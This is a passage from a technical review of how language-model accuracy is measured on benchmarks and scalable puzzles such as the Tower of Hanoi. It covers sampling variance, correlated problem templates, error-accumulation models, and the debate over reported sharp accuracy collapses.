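Zhou's and Wang's results are compatible. For Zhou's median model, V_w is about a third of V_b. If two such models have success rates on individual problems with a correlation of r, comparing them on the same problems leaves a variance of 2V_b(1 − r) from the choice of problems and 2V_w from sampling. Sampling would therefore dominate once r exceeded about 0.66. For a single model, Wang's theory makes V_b and V_w equal, so sampling doesn't dominate there either. The theory assumes that the success rates of a model with accuracy p follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p.

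Wang's finding applies to two models tested in the same cell of a success map, but not to a drop in success rate from one cell to the next.

### Many problems from one template

All of these calculations treat problems as independent draws. Many generators instead produce variants of one question by changing its names and numbers, and a model that fails one variant will often fail the others.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, which contains 250 templates derived from 100 school mathematics questions, at three levels of difficulty. A small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, answered 20 variants of each template, 64 times each. Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems with the same mix of difficulty levels, used 16 of the answers to each problem, and recorded how much the average score varied from set to set.

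| Templates | Variants of each | Standard deviation of the score | Sets whose ordinary 95% interval contained the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 | 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 | 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about 13.5 points wide in every row, because their width depends on the number of problems and not on where the problems came from. With ten templates, they missed the true score about half the time.

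The measured success rates of two variants of the same template had a correlation of 0.74. With v variants per template and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (v − 1)ρ. For ten variants this is 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7, so the ordinary interval needs to be √7.7 ≈ 2.8 times as wide. Put differently, 100 problems from ten templates are worth about 13 problems from separate templates. (The standard deviation in the table grows by 3.5 and not 2.8 because a sample of 100 templates uses up a large part of the pool of 250, which makes its score unusually steady.)

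Intervals widened in this way covered the true value between 93% and 98% of the time with 50, 20 and 10 templates. The correlation has to come from other data, such as a pilot study, because ten templates are too few to estimate how much templates differ. Resampling whole templates from the ten gave a coverage of only 85%. For pass@16, the widened intervals for ten templates covered the true value only 76% of the time.

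The correlation of 0.74 comes from one small model on one benchmark, and other settings can give different values. On SWE-bench Verified, where the tasks come from 12 software projects, Qiu found a correlation of only 0.037 between tasks from the same project.

Ordinary confidence intervals hold for generated puzzles if each instance is drawn independently, as were the lists of numbers that Laber and colleagues asked models to add. They fail if the generator makes one grid, story or chain of deductions and then produces a hundred versions of it that differ only in surface details. Suppose each cell of a map holds 100 instances from ten templates, and neighbouring cells use different templates. If the scores varied as much as Qiu's did, the difference between two cells would have a standard error of about 13 points, so even a 25-point drop would fall just short of statistical significance.

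Going from five to ten variants per template lowers the standard deviation by only about 2% at Qiu's correlation. Adding templates helps more, as does using the same templates at every problem size so that their differences partly cancel. If each cell has just one template of its own, no analysis can separate the effect of the problem parameter from the effect of the template.

### Measuring the success rate of a single instance

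Five runs are enough to estimate V_w over a whole benchmark, but they give only a rough estimate of the success rate on any one problem. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how well a model can predict its own success rate on a question. To measure that rate, they ran three models 100 times on each question in seven test sets covering facts, mathematics and general exams.

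A single answer from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to a trivia question poorly predicted its success rate on that question over 100 runs. Whether the answer was right or wrong, the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate of V_w on MATH-500. If a question has a success rate of p, the squared gap between a single score (0 or 1) and p averages p(1 − p), so the mean of p(1 − p) over all questions estimates V_w. For Qwen3-8B this mean was 0.054. The model's accuracy was 83%, which gives a total variance of 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.141, so sampling accounts for about 38% of it. The same calculation gives 39% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and almost 60% for gpt-oss-20b, compared with about 26% for Zhou's median model. This gap has no single obvious cause, because the models, problems and temperatures all differ between the two studies. The higher shares do show that Zhou's 14% is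 not a general limit on what repetition can gain.

Yang and colleagues also cut the temperature from 1.0 to 0.25. The average accuracy of gpt-oss-20b on trivia questions barely changed, from 65.1% to 65.7%, but the root-mean-square change in its success rates on individual questions was 14 percentage points. Noise between two sets of 100 runs could produce a change of at most 7 points, so a model's success rates on individual questions can change even when its average is stable.

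Measuring rare successes takes far more runs. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied how pass@k improves with training, for k up to 10,000, in Pythia, a family of older, mostly very small models. They drew at least 16,384 answers to each of 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH. If a problem had fewer than ten successes by then, they continued until it had ten or until they had drawn 32,768 answers. With ten successes, the standard error of a small estimated success rate is about a third of the rate. In total, they drew about 900 million answers.

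Schaeffer and colleagues point out that n answers set the resolution of the measurement, because a success rate below 1/n will probably look like zero. The cut-off is gradual. A problem with a rate of exactly 1/n shows no success about 37% of the time, and one with a tenth of that rate about 90% of the time. The studies differ enormously in this respect:

| Study | Runs per problem | Standard error at a 50% success rate | 95% upper bound after no successes |
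|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou (each prompt) | 5 | 22 points | 45% |
| Qiu (GSM-Symbolic) | 64 | 6 points | 4.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | 100 | 5 points | 3.0% |
| Wang (MATH-500) | about 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.3% |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | at least 16,384 | 0.4 points | 0.02% |

A problem that looks impossible in the first row could be one the model solves two times in five. This matters most just beyond the capability boundary, where zero successes in a handful of runs are easy to mistake for a collapse in the success rate.

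### Variation at temperature zero

Repeated runs are needed even at temperature zero, because outputs can still vary. Server load affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects how the results are rounded. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stochastic CHAOS* how these rounding differences can change a whole answer.

The rounding differences are tiny and usually harmless. But suppose that after "sugar, flour, and" the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A rounding difference can put "butter" ahead, and the two texts may have little in common from that word on. A long solution contains many such near-ties, and any of them can change the rest of the solution.

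Other causes act over days or months. A provider may change its hardware, update its software libraries, or release a new version of the model under an old name. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same test changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. Engineers can prevent most of the short-term variation by fixing the order of the additions, though this makes the model slower.

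Even perfectly repeatable output at temperature zero would not show a model's success rate at the temperature people use. Suppose a model starts a problem with method A 55% of the time and method B 45% of the time, and that A leads to the right answer in 20% of cases and B in 90%. Its success rate is 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.9, or about 52%. At temperature zero, the model always starts with A and continues the same way, so the measured rate will be either 0% or 100%, and most likely 0%.

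Testing at temperature zero can create an artificial sharp drop for puzzles with a single instance per cell, such as the standard Tower of Hanoi. If the output is fully repeatable, every point on the curve is either 0% or 100%, so any change is a jump, even if the success rate under normal sampling declines gradually over several sizes. Averaging over many instances per cell avoids this forced jump and gives a valid cell success rate for temperature zero, though it may differ from the rate at other temperatures.

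Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic output should not be a general goal because it hides how a model's behaviour varies. Thinking Machines treats the variation as a fault to fix. Someone mapping success rates can accept part of both positions. They need to measure the variation that comes from sampling at a stated temperature, but variation that depends on other people's server traffic is a nuisance because it may not be independent from run to run or stay the same from day to day.

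### From fixed benchmarks to the steep part of a map

A benchmark usually mixes easy and hard problems, which inflates V_b. Suppose all lists within each cell of the first section's invented map of list additions are equally hard. Then V_b is zero in every cell, and running the same list again is as informative as generating a new one from that cell. Pooling equal numbers of lists from the fifteen cells into one benchmark gives an average success rate of 48%, a V_b of 0.117 and a V_w of 0.132. Nearly half the variance now comes from differences between problems, so unlimited repetition could narrow the confidence interval by only 31%.

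Ratios measured on whole benchmarks therefore don't carry over to a cell near the capability boundary, but the total of V_b and V_w does. This total falls from 0.25 at a success rate of 50% to 0.09 at 90%, so for a given number of instances with one run each, estimates are noisiest on the steep part of the surface. How the total divides between V_b and V_w there is unknown. Zhou notes that a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty would have a higher ceiling. If the instances in a boundary cell are all about equally hard, repeated runs will help much more there than they did on the LeetCode problems.

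Problems at the same difficulty level may not be equally hard. Within each difficulty level of GSM-Symbolic, Qiu found that the template explained between 74% and 84% of the variance in success between problems. Hong and colleagues give an extreme case, a pair of golfer puzzles of which one was always solved and the other never. If problems differ that much near a boundary, the slope of the surface can also be misleading. If ten templates each went from nearly always solved to nearly never solved, but at different sizes, their combined success rate would decline gently.

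None of the five studies measured how the split between V_b and V_w changes as a problem parameter varies, so their variance ratios are a poor guide to how many runs a boundary cell needs.

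## Why accuracy can fall steeply as problems grow

A success surface can be steep even if the model is equally reliable at every step of every problem. The *constant-error model* shows how. It assumes that a solution takes L steps, that a single wrong step ruins it, and that the model gets each step right with the same probability s, given that all earlier steps were right. The chance of a flawless solution is then

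success rate = sᴸ.

### A worked example

In the Tower of Hanoi, with its 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, a model that gets 99.9% of moves right would have these success rates:

| Disks | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | 63 | 127 | 255 | 511 | 1,023 | 2,047 | 4,095 |
| Success rate | 94% | 88% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 13% | 2% |

The model gets about one move in a thousand wrong at every puzzle size, yet it solves most 8-disk puzzles and almost no 12-disk ones. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the success rate, so a rate of 60% falls to about 36%.

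Success is 90% when L = ln 0.9/ln s and 10% when L = ln 0.1/ln s. The ratio of these two lengths is ln 0.1/ln 0.9, or 21.9, whatever the value of s. In the Tower of Hanoi, the number of moves grows 21.9-fold over about 4.5 disks, so accuracy should fall from 90% to 10% over about 4.5 disks for every model, or somewhat fewer for models that already fail on very short puzzles. A model with a tenth of the error rate would have its boundary 3.3 disks higher, but the drop would be no steeper.

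A sudden drop to zero is strong evidence against this prediction only if the success rate was high at the size before. If a model's true success rate is 80% at one size, it should be about 64% with one more disk, and 25 failures in 25 runs would be practically impossible. If the rate is 30%, it should fall to about 9%, and 25 failures in 25 runs would happen about 9% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of finishing 693. Progress that looks negligible on a test of single steps can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long. In the paper's test, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in one answer with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4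 Sonnet could add up 432. If the error rate per step were constant, these results would imply roughly one error per 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one per 1,900 for Claude.

### The same curve on different axes

When the accuracy in the table is plotted against the number of disks, the curve starts near 100%, drops quickly between 8 and 12 disks and flattens out near zero. The same data plotted against the number of moves falls exponentially from the first move, halving every 693 moves. The decay looks like a threshold on the first graph because each extra disk adds twice as many moves as the one before, which makes the number of disks almost exactly the base-2 logarithm of the number of moves.

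The choice of puzzle has the same effect. In the checker-jumping puzzle, the number of moves grows only with the square of the number of checkers, so with 99.9% of moves right, success would fall from 90% to 10% between about 9 and 47 checkers of each colour. The same error rate could therefore produce a drop over 4.5 disks in one puzzle and 38 checkers in the other. Plotting success against the number of moves is a better way to compare puzzles, although it leaves out the work of choosing each move.

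### Scoring a whole answer as right or wrong

In the worked example, 99.9% of moves are correct at every problem size. The success rate falls only because larger problems need more moves and a single wrong move makes the whole solution count as a failure.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) made the best-known argument about this kind of scoring in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that it produced most of the suddenness of emergence, the sudden gains in ability that researchers had reported in larger models. Suppose that, across four models of increasing size, the chance of getting each digit of a sum right rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 99%. The chance of getting a whole five-digit answer right then rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 95%, which looks sudden. The average number of wrong digits falls much more evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.05.

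Any pass mark can turn a small difference in performance into a large difference in pass rates. An article in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?*, gives Schaeffer's example of 100 basketball players who count as successful only if they make 90% of their shots. One might pass and 99 fail, even though the average player makes 88%.

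Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic with four models of the GPT-3 family. The jumps disappeared when they counted how many tokens of an answer needed correcting, and with larger test sets they found that the small models' accuracy was above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as the constant-error model predicts. This result is the most relevant to success maps because it concerns longer problems rather than larger models. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

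Critics of the mirage argument replied that a smooth score is not always a better one. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that argument targeted, had already found three tasks where the jump also appeared under partial-credit scores. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to scoring arithmetic answers by how many single-digit corrections they need. The right answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and 2724 needs only one correction but is off by 7,000.

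*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) criticises the Brier score, a squared-error measure of a model's stated probabilities that the mirage paper used for multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in the first would average 1.5, and one that always spreads it evenly would get a better score of 0.75, even though neither uses the content of the questions. The suddenness of emergence remains contested, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

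Users of a success map often need all-or-nothing scoring, since 4,000 correct moves followed by an illegal one don't solve the puzzle. The drop in accuracy is real for them, but it isn't evidence that the model starts working differently at that size.

### Whether the error rate stays constant

To measure error rates over long tasks, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many common words. In each turn of a conversation, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But after 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of the openly available models in this test, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. If a model got 99% of turns right throughout, its chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69.

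Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, although the decline was almost zero in models with more than 200 billion parameters. When the history contained inserted errors, the models made more new ones, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models had this problem too, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

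A decline in per-step accuracy lowers the rate of flawless solutions only if it occurs in runs with no earlier mistake, since the other runs have already failed. Such a decline makes the drop steeper than sᴸ. If the chance of a first error at each step grew in proportion to the number of steps already taken, the success rate would be exp(−bL²/2), with b constant. Success would then fall from 90% to 10% as the number of steps rose 4.7-fold, which takes 2.2 more disks, compared with 4.5 under sᴸ.

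Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) found much more stable error rates in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* when they asked models for one Tower of Hanoi move at a time. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier moves. Error rates differed between models but hardly changed as the number of disks grew. The team then solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, by sampling answers for each move until one led every other by three votes.

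Voting on each move can make a long solution much more reliable. If a single answer is right with probability p, all wrong answers agree, and voting continues until one answer leads by k votes, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). With p = 0.999 and k = 3, voting picks a wrong move about once in a billion, so a million-move solution succeeds 99.9% of the time, compared with practically never without voting.

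This calculation assumes that repeated answers to the same step fail independently, but some did not. One step took 18 rounds to settle. Before the team discarded overlong and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than independence would predict.

In the checker-jumping puzzle, such steps make accuracy fall steeply. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) also asked for one move at a time and gave the models the optimal strategy. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. In checker jumping, nearly all its errors fell on a few steps. With 12 or more checkers of each colour, it got some of these steps wrong more than half the time, typically by leaving out one checker when it wrote out a long row of identical ones.

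With voting, o4-mini solved the checkers puzzle in 76% of 50 runs with 11 checkers of each colour, but only 16% with 12. The solution grew only from 143 moves to 168, so at a constant error rate the success rate would have fallen to about 72%. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but if the model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time, extra votes make that answer more certain to win. A small decline in accuracy on one step, from just above 50% to just below, can therefore make almost every solution fail. The hard steps also differed between models, which suggests that the sharp drop comes from the model rather than the puzzle.

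### Errors that occur together

Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026) use the constant-error formula in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* to explain why small models trained on puzzles fail on larger ones. They note that real errors may be correlated. Positive correlation can raise the rate of flawless solutions above the formula's prediction, so they are wrong to argue that it "can only reduce the actual success rate", which would make the formula an upper bound.

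If a model gets each of two steps right 90% of the time, it gets both right 81% of the time when the errors are independent and 90% of the time when they always occur together. In general, the chance that both steps are right is the product of their success rates plus the covariance between success on one and success on the other, so positive correlation raises it.

Over many steps, it can matter a lot whether errors are independent or concentrated in a few runs. If a model gets one step in a thousand wrong on average and its errors are independent, it completes 1,000 steps without a mistake 37% of the time. If it instead makes no errors in nine runs out of ten and gets 1% of the steps wrong in the tenth, its average error rate is the same, but 90% of runs are flawless.

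Mannem and colleagues consider mistakes that make the next step harder. This effect lowers the average accuracy of steps, but it doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, because it only begins after the first mistake. That chance depends only on how accurate each step is after a correct history, so the constant-error model defines s as that accuracy and doesn't need errors to be independent. Someone who estimates s from all steps, including those that follow a mistake, will predict too few flawless runs for a model that becomes less accurate after its own mistakes.

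Correlation also makes the drop more gradual. If the error rate per step varies from run to run and follows an exponential distribution with mean e, the overall success rate is about 1/(1 + eL), which falls from 90% to 10% over an 81-fold rise in steps, or 6.3 disks. A drop much narrower than 4.5 disks therefore suggests that error rates rise with length or size, while a much wider one suggests that they differ between runs or instances.

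The formula doesn't explain all of Mannem and colleagues' own results either. Their best model solved the Tower of Hanoi with one disk but failed every test puzzle with two or more. Two disks take three moves, so the 5% error rate in their worked example would give an 86% success rate. The model had apparently not learned the puzzle, and accumulating errors explained little of its failure. Their explanation fits better for a block-stacking puzzle with 10 blocks, where the same error rate would give a 60% success rate and the model solved 75%.

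### Small errors that add up to a wrong token

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) use the way language models process text to derive a different curve. When a model computes the next token, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight. At each step of adding two long numbers, the model needs only one digit from each number and the carry, and should ignore everything else. Raju and Netrapalli propose that it gives the irrelevant digits a little weight, and that the resulting errors add up over a long problem.

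Their theory covers tasks with one correct output, a small set of possible tokens such as digits, and a procedure that repeats the same simple operation. It starts with an ideal model that never makes a mistake. They assume that, for a particular type of prompt, the real model behaves like the ideal one with slightly wrong settings. Before choosing each token, a model computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The error is the difference between the real model's vector and the ideal model's.

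A small error does no harm, because the token closest to the model's vector is still the correct one. The theory assumes that the model picks a wrong token exactly when the length of the error exceeds a threshold, τ, so the whole answer is right if the largest error stays below τ. Using the largest error avoids multiplying the probabilities of getting each step right. Multiplying them would be unjustified because the same faulty settings affect every step, so the errors are not independent.

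The largest error can point in q independent directions, which roughly correspond to the wrong tokens that compete with the right one. Its component in each direction is normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ²c^(2α), where c is the length of the task. If the errors from different tokens are unrelated, they partly cancel and α is 1/2. If they all point in the same direction, α is 1, the value Raju and Netrapalli use.

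Accuracy is then the probability that the sum of q squared normal variables is less than τ². With r = qσ²/τ² as a measure of noise, this gives

accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2).

Here γ(x, y) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(x−1)e^(−t) from t = 0 to t = y, and Γ(x) is the same integral taken to infinity. For short tasks, y is large, so the two integrals are almost equal and accuracy is close to 100%.

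With q = 2, the formula simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares this curve, for r = 0.0001, with a constant-error curve that has the same value at c = 100:

| Length c | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulating attention errors | 100% | 98% | 63% | 22% | 6% | 1.0% | 0.25% |
| Constant error per step | 89% | 80% | 63% | 40% | 16% | 1.0% | 0.01% |

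The attention-error curve stays near 100% for longer and then falls faster. It goes from 90% to 10% over a 4.7-fold rise in length, compared with 21.9-fold for constant errors. On very long tasks, however, it falls more slowly. When y is small, e^(−t) is close to 1 throughout the integral, so γ(x, y) is approximately yˣ/x. Substituting x = q/2 and y = q/(2rc²) shows that accuracy falls in proportion to 1/c^q. With q = 2, doubling the length of an already very long task divides accuracy by four. (The paper's main text gives an exponent twice as large, but its appendix agrees with this derivation.)

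### Tests on eight tasks

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of multiplications and additions, choosing non-adjacent list elements with the largest sum, the Tower of Hanoi, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed method, binary addition, and multiplication. They usually took 200 samples for each model and length, and fitted r and q separately for each model and task.

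The Tower of Hanoi test always used 10 disks and required models to list the first c moves. The prompt supplied a rule for finding each move, and the disks had shuffled labels so that the models couldn't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still fell to near zero for large c, and the formula fitted the decline. On the fitted curves, accuracy drops to 50% at about 37 moves for DeepSeek R1, 69 for Flash and 130 for Pro. For Pro, with q = 3.0, accuracy falls from 90% at about 80 moves to 10% at about 262, which is 3.3 times as many moves. If that curve also held for complete solutions, the transition width would be only 1.7 disks.

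Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the decline comes from accumulating errors rather than from the collapse of reasoning that Shojaee and colleagues had suggested. Part of this conclusion doesn't depend on the formula. The prompt contained the rule, so the models cannot have failed for lack of a method, though they might have stopped following the rule on long answers.

The formula did not always fit well. Flash made more mistakes on short lists than it predicted. On ordinary addition, it failed completely for Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that Pro was using different methods for different lengths. When they used a prompt that spelled out one method digit by digit and avoided the word "addition", Pro's accuracy followed the curve. This supports their explanation, but the fitted value of q, the number of error directions,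 was 0.56, and a fractional number of directions is hard to interpret.

The theory also suggested that labelling each digit would reduce errors by making the right one easier for the model to find. In the standard multiplication task, models multiplied 7869 by numbers of increasing length. An alternative prompt had Flash turn each number into a polynomial, so that the digit in the hundreds place, for example, became the coefficient of x². The fitted accuracy curves reach 50% at about 8 digits for Flash and 12 for Pro with the standard prompt, and at about 17 for Flash with the polynomial prompt. The labels may explain the improvement, but the polynomial prompt also changed the method of multiplication and included an instruction to check the conversion carefully.

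### Why a good fit doesn't identify the mechanism

Different mechanisms can produce nearly the same curve. The value of α depends on whether errors from different tokens reinforce each other or partly cancel, but α = 1/2 and α = 1 fitted the data equally well, with an average misfit of 0.49 in both cases. Raju and Netrapalli chose α = 1 because it gave smaller values of q, which are easier to interpret as a number of competing tokens. Even with that choice, q for the chain of multiplications and additions was 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek R1 and 1.0 for Pro, although the set of possible wrong answers was the same for all three.

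They also acknowledge that they chose the normal distribution for convenience, and a different distribution would give a different curve. They report that a constant-error formula fits poorly, but that formula has one adjustable parameter and theirs has two. It would be fairer to compare theirs with another two-parameter curve, such as an S-shaped logistic curve in the logarithm of c. They did not measure attention inside the models, so the evidence for that part of the theory is indirect.

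Running a model repeatedly on the same lists could test the theory more directly. In the theory, errors come from the input and not from the randomness of sampling. Taken literally, this means a model should always solve a particular list or always fail on it, so nearly all the variance in a cell would be between instances. If every step instead had the same independent chance of error, all the variance would be within instances. Raju and Netrapalli used a different prompt each time, so their data can't separate the two cases, but two runs on each of a few hundred lists near the 50% point could.

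## Experiments that enlarge a puzzle step by step

The best-known sharp drops come from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple. They chose puzzles partly because they suspected that mathematics benchmarks had leaked into training data. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants did better. Puzzles also let them raise the difficulty one disk or one checker at a time and verify every move with a program.

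### The Apple study

The study used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In checker jumping, n red and n blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty cell. A checker can move into the empty cell by sliding forward or by jumping over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks into a prescribed order, moving only the top block of a stack.

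| Puzzle | What grows | Fewest moves | Where accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2ⁿ − 1 | from 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker jumping | checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 | about 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor–agent pairs | depends on pairs and boat size | mostly from 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly proportional to blocks | by 30 blocks |

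The team mainly compared models with and without long reasoning. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model. They also measured the accuracy of o3-mini at two effort settings and of a smaller model derived from R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could use up to 64,000 tokens per answer. At each puzzle size, the team analysed 25 samples per model, keeping only answers in the requested format. A simulator played the moves one by one and accepted any legal solution, however long.

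Most of the accuracies appear only as plotted curves. The text reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect on 5 disks, and that R1 solved 18.2% of its runs on 8 disks and collapsed at 9. It also reports that R1 solved 44.1% on Blocks World with 4 blocks. The number of runs behind each point is unclear, because neither percentage can come from exactly 25 runs. Four right answers in 22 would give 18.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 7% to 39%, but 44.1% requires at least 34 runs.

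Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes. On small puzzles, models without long reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, both kinds scored near zero, so reasoning had only raised the size at which accuracy collapsed.

The reasoning models' thinking grew longer with puzzle size at first, then shrank as they approached the collapse, although most of the token budget was still unused. The decline was clearest in o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a limit on how far these models can scale up their effort.

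In a further test, the prompt included an algorithm for the puzzle. Accuracy in both the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping still collapsed at about the same sizes as without it, even though following a known procedure should take much less work than finding one. The Hanoi pseudocode is a complete solution, but it is recursive, so the model has to track many nested calls to know which move comes next. The checkers pseudocode is a backtracking search that tries every move and retreats from dead ends. It doesn't specify which move to make, so the checkers result shows little about whether models can follow a known solution.

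### One problem per size

Like the Tower of Hanoi, the other three puzzles had only one instance at each size as the team set them up, so the samples only measure how much results vary across repeated attempts at the same instance. Blocks World allows many starting and target arrangements for a given number of blocks, but the team always used the same pattern. Other arrangements of 4 blocks might be much easier or harder for R1 than the one it solved 44.1% of the time.

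Using one instance per size also weakens a test that the team added in a revised version of the paper. Critics had suggested that random sampling over thousands of tokens caused the collapse, so the team reran R1 at temperature zero. It failed from 8 disks in the Tower of Hanoi and from 4 blocks in Blocks World. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that sampling is not the main cause, since removing it did not help. But at temperature zero, repeated runs on a single instance give the same result, so any change in accuracy between sizes would be a jump, whatever its cause. In Blocks World, the collapse came at 4 blocks at temperature zero and at 30 blocks with sampling at a temperature of 1.

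### Accuracy by number of disks

A later study reports the figures that the Apple paper only plots. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 2 to 12 disks, skipping 9 and 11. They varied the labels on the pegs to discourage memorised answers. These are the success rates, published in July 2026, for models that were mostly new in 2025:

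| Model | 5 disks | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 99% | 95% | 83% | 61% | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 96% | 82% | 55% | 16% | 2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98% | 92% | 74% | 41% | 8% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 96% | 88% | 66% | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 85% | 60% | 29% | 5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 80% | 52% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

Success declines steeply but not suddenly, and adding one disk never lowers it by more than 33 percentage points. With linear interpolation between the measured sizes, success falls from 90% to 10% over an increase of 3.8 to 4.9 disks, depending on the language model. The constant-error model predicts about 4.5.

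The figures are approximate. The study describes 30 problems per size, but a rate of 2% cannot come from 30 runs, because a single success would be about 3%. R1's 29% on 8 disks is consistent with the 18.2% in the Apple paper, because the gap is about one standard error with 25 to 30 runs in each study.

R1's collapse at 9 disks is less striking when compared with what a constant error rate predicts. At that rate, an 18.2% success rate on 8 disks implies about 3% on 9, and a model that succeeds 3% of the time would fail all 25 runs about 43% of the time. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, had criticised the Apple paper for lacking both confidence intervals and a baseline of this kind.

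### Did the models run out of space?

A complete Hanoi solution for many disks is very long, and critics soon asked whether the models had hit the output limit. The most widely read reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token budget. But Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before 9 disks, well short of that limit. Khan and colleagues also put the limit at 13 disks and are wrong to say that this matches the reported failures, because accuracy was already collapsing at 7 or 8 disks. A solution for 8 disks takes about 2,500 tokens, or 4% of the budget.

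Shojaee and colleagues dropped all sizes above 12 disks from the revised paper and replied with evidence about where the errors occur. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with 10 disks, around move 100 of 1,023. If a model had only run out of space, its moves would have been correct until its answer broke off.

They also report that models sometimes made their first error before move 50 with 12 disks, even though they had got past move 100 with 10 disks. If the error rate per move were constant, adding disks would not make the first error come earlier. So if those positions are typical, the error rate rises with the number of disks, but the difference could be due to chance if they come from only a few runs.

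The token limit does matter for the largest puzzles that Igbinedion and colleagues tested. They state that every puzzle fitted within the models' limits, but they estimate that Claude models use about 25 tokens per move in their format. At that rate, a 12-disk solution would take about 102,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 available to the Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0% on 12 disks is therefore uninformative. Its 41% on 8 disks is not affected, since that solution needs only about 6,400 tokens.

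*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output-limit explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time, with each new request starting from the position the model had reached. The model made 10 attempts at each size from 3 to 10 disks. It succeeded less often as disks were added and failed consistently from about 8 disks, although it never had to give the whole solution in one response.

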